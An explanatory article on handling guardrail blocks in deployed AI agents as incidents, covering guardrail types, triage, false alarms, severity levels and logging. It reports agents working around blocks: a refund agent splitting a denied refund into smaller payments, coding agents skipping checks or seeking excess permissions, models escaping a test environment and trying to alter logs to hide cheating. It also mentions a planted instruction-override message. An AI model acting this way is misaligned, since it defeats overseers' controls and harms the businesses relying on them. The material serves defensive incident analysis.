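# Treating guardrail violations in deployed AI systems as incidents: triage, root-cause analysis and redesign

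## Guardrails, exceptions and incidents

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that blocks, alters or flags an input, output or action when it crosses a set limit. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and, increasingly, around agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to search a database or pay out money. When a guardrail fires, the surrounding software usually blocks the step, logs the event and continues. Programmers call this a *handled exception*, an error that software catches and deals with automatically, with no further inquiry.

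An organisation can also treat some of these events as *incidents*. An incident has an owner and an investigation, and stays open until someone has decided what to change. The reason to investigate is that a guardrail stops, at best, one bad action and leaves in place whatever led the system to attempt it. People disagree about how many blocked actions deserve this effort, since a successful block means no harm occurred.

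### The main kinds of guardrail

The most familiar kind of guardrail is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, here roughly "allowed" and "not allowed". An input classifier screens the user's message before the main model answers it, and an output classifier screens the answer before the user sees it. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, includes among its examples Llama Guard, a separate language model that does only this screening. Because a classifier of this sort runs on every message, its compute use and false alarms matter a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for a two-stage system. The AI developer Anthropic explains in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first stage screens every exchange with a probe of the main model's internal activity,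 which takes little compute, and the second uses a stronger classifier to examine only the exchanges that look suspicious.

Text classifiers do less well on actions. *AgentTrust* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard's classification of that command depends on the surrounding words, even though what matters is that the deletion is irreversible.

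Fixed rules are simpler. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* mentions blocklists of terms, input length limits and filters that match character patterns. These rules take little compute and are predictable, but they catch only what somebody anticipated.

A permission check sits between an agent and its tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes software that intercepts every request an agent makes through a gateway and compares it with written policies before the agent can use the tool. Some permission checks leave the decision to a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an approval step that pauses the agent until someone accepts or rejects the action. People are bad at this when the requests keep coming. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced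 one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, but Anthropic has a product to promote, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so engineers protecting their own code might catch more.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that restricts which files, networks and machines an agent can reach. It does not prevent the agent from taking permitted but unwise actions. For example, if the agent can reach the company's payment tool from inside the sandbox, the sandbox does not limit the size of the payment.

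The last kind is the monitor that reads a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, describes a monitor that covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning (known as *chain-of-thought monitoring*), and sends the more severe cases to a human within 30 minutes. That is quick for a review but far too slow to stop a payment. The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 can pause a running session.

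### One refund, handled two ways

AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* includes working code for a small refund system. The agent calls a refund tool with an order number, an amount and, optionally, a reason. One policy permits the call if the caller is the refund agent and the amount is below $500, and the policy engine refuses any call that no policy permits. AWS supplies two tests, a refund of $450 that should go through and one of $750 that should not.

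Suppose a shop runs this system and requires an employee's approval before refunding $500 or more on any order. A customer writes that a $750 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent accepts the complaint and calls the refund tool with an amount of 750. The permission check denies the call, so no money moves.

What happens next depends on the shop's setup. If the block is a handled exception, very little happens. In programming, an exception is a signal that interrupts a program's normal course until other code catches it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that, by default, a guardrail raises an exception when it detects a violation, and the developer decides what to do with it. In the sample code in OpenAI's guide to human review, the catching code prints "Guardrail blocked the request." and does nothing else. The sample is documentation and shouldn't be taken as advice on running a shop, but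 a shop that copied it would have a log line recording that a refund failed and no account of why the agent asked for $750.

The agent is still talking to the customer after the block. Letting an agent continue can be a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can block actions by its coding agent. The agent receives each denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. Anthropic's reason is that a mistaken block then leads to one retry instead of ruining the session. The shop has neither the instruction nor the limit on denials. Its agent tries again with two refunds of $375 each, and both go through because they are under $500. The customer has now received $750 back on one order without an employee's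 approval, and the log contains one denial followed by two ordinary successes.

If the block is an incident, an employee takes charge of it and saves the conversation, the agent's instructions and the model version. Next comes the *root-cause analysis*, an inquiry into the conditions that produced the failure, detailed enough to show what to change. "The agent asked for too much" is not an adequate finding because it doesn't show what to change. The customer's message may have contained a planted command (OpenAI's guide to building agents illustrates its guardrails with a message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000). Or the agent may have looked up the shop's help page, which promises a full refund for broken goods and doesn't mention a limit. Suppose the cause was the help page. The investigator also reads the record of what happened after the denial and finds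 the two payments of $375.

The *incident review*, also called a postmortem, is the written account of all this: what happened, the causes and the resulting actions, usually written without blaming individuals. One action is to correct the help page. That would make this particular failure less likely, but the next model, or the next odd complaint, could still produce a pair of smaller refunds. So the review also sets a *design constraint*, a testable requirement that every later version of the system must meet:

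> The total refunded on one order stays below $500 unless an employee has approved the larger amount.

A tester can check this in a minute by attempting two refunds of $375. The constraint applies to the order as a whole, whereas the original policy checked each call separately. It also sets a numeric limit. AWS warns developers against conditions such as a "reasonable" amount, because a policy engine needs a specific threshold to apply.

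If the agent had given up after the denial, the event would have been a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, in this case because a guardrail stopped it. Anthropic describes a near miss at its own offices that could have done much more damage. During a long session, its coding agent attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is a small group of programs running together on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic calls this an incident that the classifier prevented, but laws and public databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Within a company the question is simpler, because an event becomes an incident when the company decides to investigate it, whether or not anyone was harmed.

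### Triggers and violations

A *trigger* is one firing of a guardrail, correct or not. A *violation* is behaviour that crosses a set limit, even if no guardrail fired. A team that uses one word for both will misread its logs.

Anthropic has published error rates that show how far apart the two can be. Its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' coding agents, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Suppose a guardrail with those rates watches 100,000 actions, and one action in every thousand is a violation. (The one in a thousand is invented for the arithmetic.) The four possible outcomes then look like this:

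| Outcome | Limit crossed? | Guardrail fired? | In the refund shop | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | Yes | Yes | A $750 refund that nobody approved | 83 |
| Miss | Yes | No | Two $375 refunds on one order | 17 |
| False block | No | Yes | A $750 refund that an employee did approve, which the policy has no way to register | 400 |
| Correct pass | No | No | A single $450 refund | 99,500 |

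The guardrail fires 483 times, but only 83 of those triggers, about one in six, are violations. It misses another 17 violations. The number of triggers is therefore a poor measure of how often the system misbehaves. Triggers would also fall, with no drop in violations, if the shop raised the threshold in its policy to $800 and left its own rule unchanged.

The 17% figure is uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes violations that nobody noticed, which are presumably the hardest to catch.

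Some guardrail triggers are deliberate. Over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief, OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of coding sessions, and many of them came from staff who were provoking the system on purpose to test it. A trigger also doesn't always block the action. AWS offers a log-only mode, meant for testing, in which the policy engine records its decisions but lets every request through. If a shop forgot to switch this mode off, the engine would log the $750 refund without stopping it.

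Misses are hard to detect because a guardrail that fails to fire leaves no record of the failure. Often it was not running at that point. In OpenAI's software for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so they do not run again if a reception agent passes the customer to a refund agent. Someone has to notice the result by other means. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. An organisation that opens incidents only from its guardrail logs would not learn of these failures, so the refund shop would also need to check its accounts and complaints.

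### Where the practice comes from

Investigating failures in this way is older than AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting reports of accidents and near misses, which investigators use to study single cases and to find patterns across many. Aviation has a standard scheme for classifying causes, which starts with the unsafe act and works back through the conditions around it and the supervision above it to the organisation as a whole. Software operations teams do something similar when they write a review after an outage. AI has adopted these practices only in part. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI, though individual companies keep their own records. Anthropic, for example, has an internal log of agent misbehaviour,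 which it used to illustrate what its classifier should block. One entry describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code.

Most of these methods assume a system in *production*, meaning in real use rather than development or testing. A company's internal use of its own AI counts as production and has supplied some of the most detailed accounts. The failures that OpenAI described in July 2026 arose partly while its own staff were using a long-running model, and its pre-deployment tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added the session monitor and then restored access for a limited group. Other instructive cases happened outside deployment. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) sorts 22 incidents by setting. Only one happened in deployment, while twelve happened in evaluations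 and six in internal tests. In the other three, an environment meant for training or evaluation reached services open to the public. This distribution probably reflects where developers look hardest and what they choose to disclose, so it is weak evidence that deployed agents are safer. But anyone who wants to learn from published cases will have to study many tests that went wrong.

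## Deciding which guardrail triggers become incidents

A busy guardrail fires far more often than anyone can investigate, so an organisation has to choose which triggers to treat as incidents. Investigating a successful block can teach the organisation something about the violations that got through. The main argument against doing so is the number of blocks.

### Why investigate a successful block

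Every guardrail misses some violations, and the ones it catches are the easiest evidence to get about the ones it misses. A guardrail that catches 95% of violations lets one through for every 19 it stops. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 83% on a small sample of overreaching coding agents, and at that rate one gets through for about every five stopped. So when correct blocks become more common, misses probably have too, although the log records only the blocks.

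That inference holds only if the violations a guardrail misses resemble those it catches, which is sometimes the case. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. An investigation of a blocked overwrite would examine the same agent behaviour. Deliberate attackers, however, search for whatever the guardrail doesn't catch, so their failed attempts may be a poor guide to their successful ones.

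Unlike blocking, an investigation can also reduce misses by leading to a redesign. If the redesign halves the number of times an agent attempts a forbidden action, catches and misses both fall by half. For a guardrail that catches 95% of attempts, this prevents as many misses as raising the catch rate to 97.5%.

Another argument is that the people who watch the system come to regard violations as normal when they keep happening and nothing bad follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Engineers had warned that cold weather endangered the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules, but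 found from the records that NASA had followed its own decision process consistently. After each flight, engineers examined the seals, worked out what had gone wrong and applied a fix. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers and managers could "carry on as if nothing was wrong", in Vaughan's words, which appear in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Reviewers used each previous verdict as their standard, so they accepted more and more damage without anyone deciding that they should.

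In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. On a flight a few months earlier, a large piece of foam had hit a booster rocket. Managers asked engineers to explore redesigns but, according to Spaceflight Now, did not declare an "in-flight anomaly". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat foam losses as a maintenance problem between flights, even though the losses violated the shuttle's design requirements. In effect, NASA had triaged a known foam strike into a category that let the shuttles keep flying.

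The comparison with guardrails holds only in part. Foam should never have come off the tank, but an input classifier exists because some users will ask for forbidden things, so a thousand blocked user requests can mean that everything is working. A thousand blocked attempts by the company's own agent to pay out unapproved refunds are much more like the foam loss, because the agent is part of the system and keeps doing something the design rules out. Vaughan's work therefore supports investigating what the system attempts much more strongly than what users attempt.

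### Why most triggers should stay exceptions

In a hypothetical service that handles 10 million requests a day, 1 in 10,000 requests crosses a limit. The service's guardrail catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Each day, it correctly blocks 950 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly blocks about 50,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 51,000 triggers are therefore real violations. Reviewing each trigger for two minutes would take about 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts.

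The share of real triggers in this example is low even though the guardrail isn't a bad one. Violations are rare, and even a small error rate on 10 million harmless requests produces many false triggers. This is the *base-rate* problem, which also affects medical screening for rare diseases.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5% rate. Cunningham et al. report refusal rates on real traffic of 0.38% for an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers and 0.05% for the newer version. The table applies those rates to the same example and, for simplicity, treats every refusal as a false block.

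| Harmless requests blocked | False triggers a day | Correct triggers a day | Share that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (assumed) | 50,000 | 950 | 1.9% | 1,700 hours |
| 0.38% (earlier classifiers) | 38,000 | 950 | 2.4% | 1,300 hours |
| 0.05% (newer classifiers) | 5,000 | 950 | 16% | 200 hours |

The assumption of 0.5% was roughly right for the earlier generation but is pessimistic for the best current system. Even that system would occupy about 25 reviewers full-time, and five in six of their cases would be false. These classifiers also look only for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower target than "anything our agent shouldn't do". Lowering the false-block rate also usually means missing more violations. The fast first stage of Anthropic's coding-agent classifier wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses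 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the slower second stage reduces false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, the figures quoted earlier.

The share of false alarms in the worked example is 98%. By comparison, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that 11.0% of the incidents raised by automated monitors in Microsoft's AI cloud services were false alarms, against 3.8% in its other cloud services. They considered 11.0% notably high because chasing false alarms delays engineers in resolving real incidents.

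Even if the false triggers could be removed, investigating the remaining 950 a day would be impossible. Google's *Being On-Call* puts the average work on an incident in its software services at six hours, including the root-cause analysis, the written review and the bug fixes. At that rate, 950 incidents would take 5,700 hours of work a day. Google concludes that an engineer on a 12-hour shift can handle at most two incidents, so a post staffed around the clock can handle at most four a day. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large software services running) sets nearly the same limit, because engineers who regularly get more than two events a shift can't investigate thoroughly and stop learning from the failures.

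Most of the 950 wouldn't be worth investigating anyway, because typically a user asked for something forbidden and the guardrail refused, as its designers intended. Blocks can be routine even for coding agents, where the system itself proposes the action. At Gusto, a company that uses Anthropic's coding agent, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier works without getting in the way.

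Too many alerts also make people worse at reading them (*alert fatigue*). In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, those who saw the planted dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways from those with short ones, and approving a command beforehand isn't the same job as reviewing an alert afterwards. Still, real use looks similar. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. They may reject a plan over taste as well as danger, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but people evidently do read requests that seem worth answering.

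Monitoring, then, has to produce few messages and good ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes testing this by whether engineers learn to ignore the messages. It recommends that each message name the outcome at stake and ask a question the reader can answer in one line. The message should also list the options, recommend one and explain why the software couldn't decide alone.

Sorting by severity helps more than better wording. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes monitors that produced 10,453 findings over 220 runs of an agent system. Fixed rules based on each finding's severity and the kind of monitor that produced it cut these to 243 for people to read. The monitors that looked inside single runs produced about 46 findings per run, all of them marginal, and those findings didn't separate runs with task errors from clean ones. Of the 243,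 220 came from a monitor of the system's structure that fired exactly once in every run, so a reviewer who grouped repeats might have had only a couple of dozen separate problems to consider.

### Counting triggers with a rate alarm

An organisation that doesn't read its triggers can still count them, and a sudden rise may deserve an incident when no single trigger does. The 950 correct triggers a day in the example come to about 40 an hour. Suppose a second check separates them from the false ones well enough for the company to count them alone. If they arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the hourly counts follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average:

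> √40 ≈ 6.3, and 40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59

An alarm set three standard deviations above the average therefore goes off at 59 triggers in an hour. This happens by chance in about 0.3% of hours, or roughly once a fortnight, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms.

Real triggers are seldom independent. A user who gets a refusal rephrases and tries again. A coding agent under Anthropic's rules can be denied up to twenty times in a session before the software stops it. Suppose the 40 triggers come in eight bursts of five. The average is the same, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is five times as large, so the standard deviation is about 14 and the three-deviation threshold rises to 82. If a company left its threshold at 59, the alarm would go off whenever twelve bursts fell within an hour. That happens by chance in about 11% of hours, or two to three times a day, and within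 a month nobody would respond to it.

One remedy is to count the users or sessions with triggers instead of the triggers themselves. Traffic also rises and falls over the day, so the company can compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks or measure a proportion instead of a count. For example, Chen and colleagues reproduce a Microsoft monitor that raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. They point out that a lower threshold or a shorter window would make it more sensitive but probably produce more false alarms.

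Counting all 51,000 triggers together would be much less useful. They average about 2,120 an hour, with a threshold near 2,260. If real violations tripled, they would add about 80 triggers an hour, and the expected total would still be well below the threshold. When a baseline updates itself, a slow rise in violations can become part of it, much like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described. If violations rise from 40 an hour to 60 over a year, an alarm that compares each week with the last few may never fire, so the company also needs a fixed ceiling that only a named person can raise.

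A rate alarm can't catch a rare, severe event, such as an agent trying to delete a production database, because the event adds only one to the count of triggers.

### A triage rule

Volume rules out investigating everything, and Vaughan's shuttle study shows the danger of investigating nothing that ended well. What separates the two kinds of trigger is mostly who originated the forbidden act and how bad it would have been. The following rule is a synthesis of these arguments and not an established standard:

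1. When a guardrail blocks a user's attempt to get something forbidden, count it and read a random sample.
2. When the system itself attempts a serious forbidden action, open an incident, even if a guardrail stopped it.
3. When a serious violation gets past the guardrails, always open an incident, however it came to light.

False blocks belong with the counted events, since the usual response is to adjust the guardrail. They become an incident when they shut out many legitimate users at once. Among the high-severity incidents at Microsoft that Chen and colleagues analysed, 3.8% were content-filter malfunctions, which either let harmful text through or blocked valid requests.

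Two blocked actions inside Anthropic show what the second part of the rule would catch. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the coding agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Nobody had asked for either action. Both can recur with a different employee, and both suggest something to change, such as the roles the agent can assign.

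It isn't always clear whether a trigger is a user's attempt or the system's. If an agent obeys an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page, the agent has wrongly treated information as an order. This counts as the system's attempt, because the company can change how the agent handles web pages but not what they contain. The harder case is when a chatbot writes forbidden text and an output classifier blocks it, because the user asked for the text but the model's training to refuse also failed. It seems reasonable to count these blocks separately from blocks on user messages, and to open an incident if they are severe or if one technique starts to work repeatedly. When Anthropic grades coding sessions, it avoids a strict division. It has a model score how explicitly the user asked for the action, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gives harm a separate score.

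A team can't tell whether the guardrail or the agent needs work until somebody has looked at a few cases, so the rule includes blocks that did no harm. Sometimes the time would be better spent improving the guardrail, as is probably the case when the guardrail has a known flaw that is easy to fix.

### Severity levels

The rule depends on the word "serious", which needs a definition that two people would apply the same way, even when tired. Anthropic's harm score uses fixed examples. A 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A 7 is damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 0 is a fully reversible action on one machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, 2.4% of those under the classifier contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the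 user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those in which people approved each action. A model graded the actions, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that a severity threshold would exclude most flagged sessions.

A small organisation doesn't need eleven grades, so the four levels below adapt the same idea to the refund shop. Like the triage rule, they are a synthesis.

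| Level | Harm if nothing stops the action | Example in the refund shop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irreversible, and affects the whole company or many customers | The agent sends the customer database to an outside address | Open an incident at once, at any hour |
| 2 | Serious damage to live systems or to a customer | The agent deletes order records | Open an incident the same day |
| 3 | Limited and recoverable | The agent requests one unapproved refund of $750 | Count it; open an incident if it recurs or the agent works around the block |
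| 4 | None beyond the session | The agent requests a refund on an order number that doesn't exist | Count it |

"Serious" means levels 1 and 2. The levels rate the harm that would have followed if nothing had stopped the action. If they rated actual harm, every successful block would be rated level 4, and the shop would repeat NASA's mistake with the foam. Legal definitions of a reportable incident mostly depend on harm that has occurred, so a company needs to keep its own levels separate from them.

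The $750 refund on its own is a level 3 event that the shop would only count. It becomes an incident when the agent splits it into two payments of $375. The total is the same, but an agent that has worked around one limit may work around others, including those that protect the customer database. Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour includes a closely similar case, in which a check blocked a software deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

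### Grouping repeats

If the shop's help page causes 300 agents to ask for $750 in one week, the shop has one problem. Google would count these requests as one incident, because it defines an incident as the set of events and alerts that share a root cause and that a team would discuss in a single postmortem. The definition is sensible but hard to apply during triage, when nobody knows the root cause yet.

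Investigators therefore have to start by guessing which triggers share a cause. Triggers from one session belong together, as do triggers within a day or so of each other that involve the same rule, tool and agent version. An investigator can later merge two groups that turn out to have one cause, or split a group that has several. Error messages are a poor basis for grouping. A sample Microsoft alert reproduced by Chen and colleagues lists 82 failures under five descriptions, and the largest entry, with 52 failures, records only that a call to another service failed. The cause was an expired security key, which appears in an entry with six failures. Grouping by message would have produced five incidents and drawn most of the attention to the wrong one.

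Teams should keep a running count of each incident's repeats, because a level 3 event that happens 300 times may add up to level 2. Grouping repeats under a "known issue" also carries a risk, because the team may stop examining new triggers, much as foam strikes came to be treated as routine maintenance. Reopening the decision whenever the count doubles would limit this risk, provided that the team compares the total with the original limit and not with the last figure it accepted. A repeat after the fix is live should be opened as a new incident, since either the fix or the diagnosis was wrong.

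Incident counts still aren't comparable between companies. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count a single model's failure across many deployments. A company that reports 12 incidents may group more failures into each incident than one that reports 200.

### Finding the misses

Someone has to look for misses or wait for complaints, which matter more than one might expect. The 38.3% share of human-reported incidents cited earlier comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. In the company's other cloud services, the share was 13.7%. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors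 were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. The second is that the monitors were less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 in the other services.

The data are old, come from a single company and mostly concern ordinary faults. Of the high-severity cases that the researchers studied closely, about 85% were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output from a model. But they note that users often report the last kind, so the share of guardrail failures reported by people could well be higher than 38.3%. Engineers took longer to resolve incidents reported by people than those raised by monitors, partly because a monitor's alert often comes with a link to instructions.

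Some violations go undetected because the monitor does not cover the traffic in which they occur. In a pilot assessment of Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that the monitoring did not cover agent traffic outside the company's coding tool. It also missed all calls made by subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent delegates parts of its work (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A more accurate monitor would still have missed violations in that traffic. Listing every route by which an agent can act, with the guardrail that covers each, is tedious but reveals such gaps quickly.

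For traffic that the guardrail does cover, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people regularly review a sample of the cases it did not flag. In the large service from the worked example, a plain random sample is nearly useless because only 50 of the roughly 9.95 million unflagged requests each day are misses, or about one in 200,000. A reviewer would have to read around 600,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

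The sample has to concentrate on requests where misses are most likely. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged requests scored just below the guardrail's threshold, and 40 of the 50 misses are among them. The rate there is one in 2,500, so a sample of 7,500 gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Reading that many would take people about 250 hours, but it is a modest job for an AI reviewer. The company must then weight the result to reflect its real traffic. Three misses in that sample would imply about 40 among the 100,000 borderline requests. Applying the sample's rate to the whole service would wrongly give 4,000 misses a day. The requests that scored as clearly harmless need a smaller sample of their own, because a guardrail can give a harmful request a very low score.

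Sampling of this sort finds violations of limits already written down. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find failures that nobody had anticipated. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and look for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change, quote their evidence and score the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, AI models group the findings into themes, so that a person sees patterns instead of millions of transcripts.

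Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and received code that looked fine but deleted entire rows without a backup when run. Another waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not do. A filter for forbidden content would not have flagged either conversation.

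Doubling the likelihood of a violation helps only modestly if violations are rare. At one in 10,000, doubling the rate gives one in 5,000, so the worsening mood only narrows the search and the judges still have to identify the violations. Sheahan tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. Newer models were better both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. But the test set contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, so precision measured on it will be too high, for the same base-rate reason that makes manual review of triggers unworkable. The judges passed a better check by reproducing, from conversations alone, known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm.

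The method also depends on the user being unhappy, and someone who wanted forbidden help and got it has no reason to sound upset. In one published case, a probable romance scam, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card. The judges noticed the conversation only because the message was full of distress, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate. A company still needs samples and outside complaints to find misuse of this kind. A search through old conversations may also turn up a serious miss weeks later, when the company has already replaced the model and deleted the logs an investigator would need.

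## Preserving the evidence and containing the failure

Some of that evidence can disappear within hours, for example if someone corrects the web page that misled the agent. Meanwhile the failure may still be doing harm. The first responders have to stop it and save what an investigator will need, but some quick ways of stopping a failure erase the evidence.

### What an investigator needs

An engineer can often reconstruct an ordinary software fault from the code and an error message, because the same input usually produces the same result. A language model's failure is harder to reconstruct because the output depends on chance and on the model's whole *context*, which is all the text it received, including instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents. The software draws each word at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws the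 less likely words, and a number called a *seed* fixes the sequence of draws.

Ezell and colleagues sort the information that agent incidents require into three groups:

- **Activity logs** cover every input and output, both of the model and of each component around it. They include prompts, retrieved content, written reasoning, actions and the outputs of guardrails, with times and session identifiers.
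- **System documentation and access** covers the exact model and system version, the temperature and seed, and a log of changes to the model and the surrounding code. Investigators of a severe incident may also need access to the model itself.
- **Tool information** covers what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors and whose credentials the agent used. It also covers the state of the tool before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

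Only some of this evidence belongs in an incident report. Ezell and colleagues would include the model version and temperature in the report, and have the developer keep the complete prompts and show them to investigators on request.

For a guardrail failure, the company should also record the guardrail's version, the score it gave and the threshold it applied. If a classifier gave a harmful message 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80, a small adjustment might have caught it. A score of 0.05 means the classifier didn't recognise the message as harmful at all. The company has to set up this logging deliberately. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that standard security monitoring doesn't capture shifts in a classifier's confidence.

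The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes a shorter minimum: prompts, outputs, tool calls, the queries sent to the retrieval system, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The refund shop also has to save the text its agent received from each query. If the shop corrects its help page on Tuesday, an investigator who repeats Monday's query on Wednesday will get the corrected page.

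### A record of one blocked refund

Suppose the shop's log contains only this line about the $750 coffee machine:

> 14:02:11 Refund denied: blocked by policy

A planted command, a misleading help page and a false block on a refund that an employee had approved would all leave this same line, and each needs a different repair. A useful record of the same event might look like this (the values are invented):

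| Field | Recorded value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name, not "latest" | Which model to test |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text | The agent had no instruction about refund limits |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, no seed available | Another run may turn out differently |
| Customer's messages | Full text of a complaint about a broken machine | There was no planted command |
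| Retrieved document | Help page as it stood that day, full text | The page promised a full refund and gave no limit |
| Permissions | Refund tool, any order, below $500 per call | Nothing limited the total per order |
| Input classifier | Version 2.3, score 0.04, threshold 0.80 | The message came nowhere near a block |
| Permission check | Policy version 6, blocking mode, 750 against a limit of 500 | The check worked as written |
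| Employee approval | None on file | This was not a false block |
| Tool calls | $750 denied, then $375 and $375 permitted | The agent worked around the denial |
| Refunded on the order | $0 before, $750 after | The money left anyway |

Half of these rows describe events before or after the block, so a guardrail that logs only its own decision can't fill them in. The software has to record the whole session and attach the guardrail's decision to it.

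The agent must not be able to change the record. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The models explicitly discussed these attempts in their written reasoning, which is a good reason to save the reasoning too. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found such reasoning to be an unreliable account of a model's goals.

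### Retention and privacy

A record this complete contains customers' names, purchases and whatever else they typed. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends continuing to log but protecting the logs as archives of sensitive data. Text logs are rarely too large to store. Ten million requests a day at 20 kilobytes each would fill about 6 terabytes in a month, which is modest for a service of that size. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because every stored conversation can leak or be used in ways the customer never agreed to.

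Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. They would also allow longer periods where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, for example when an agent can buy things through a user's account. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stored nothing by default. Such agreements may make a thorough investigation impossible, so Ezell and colleagues see a case for restricting who can have them.

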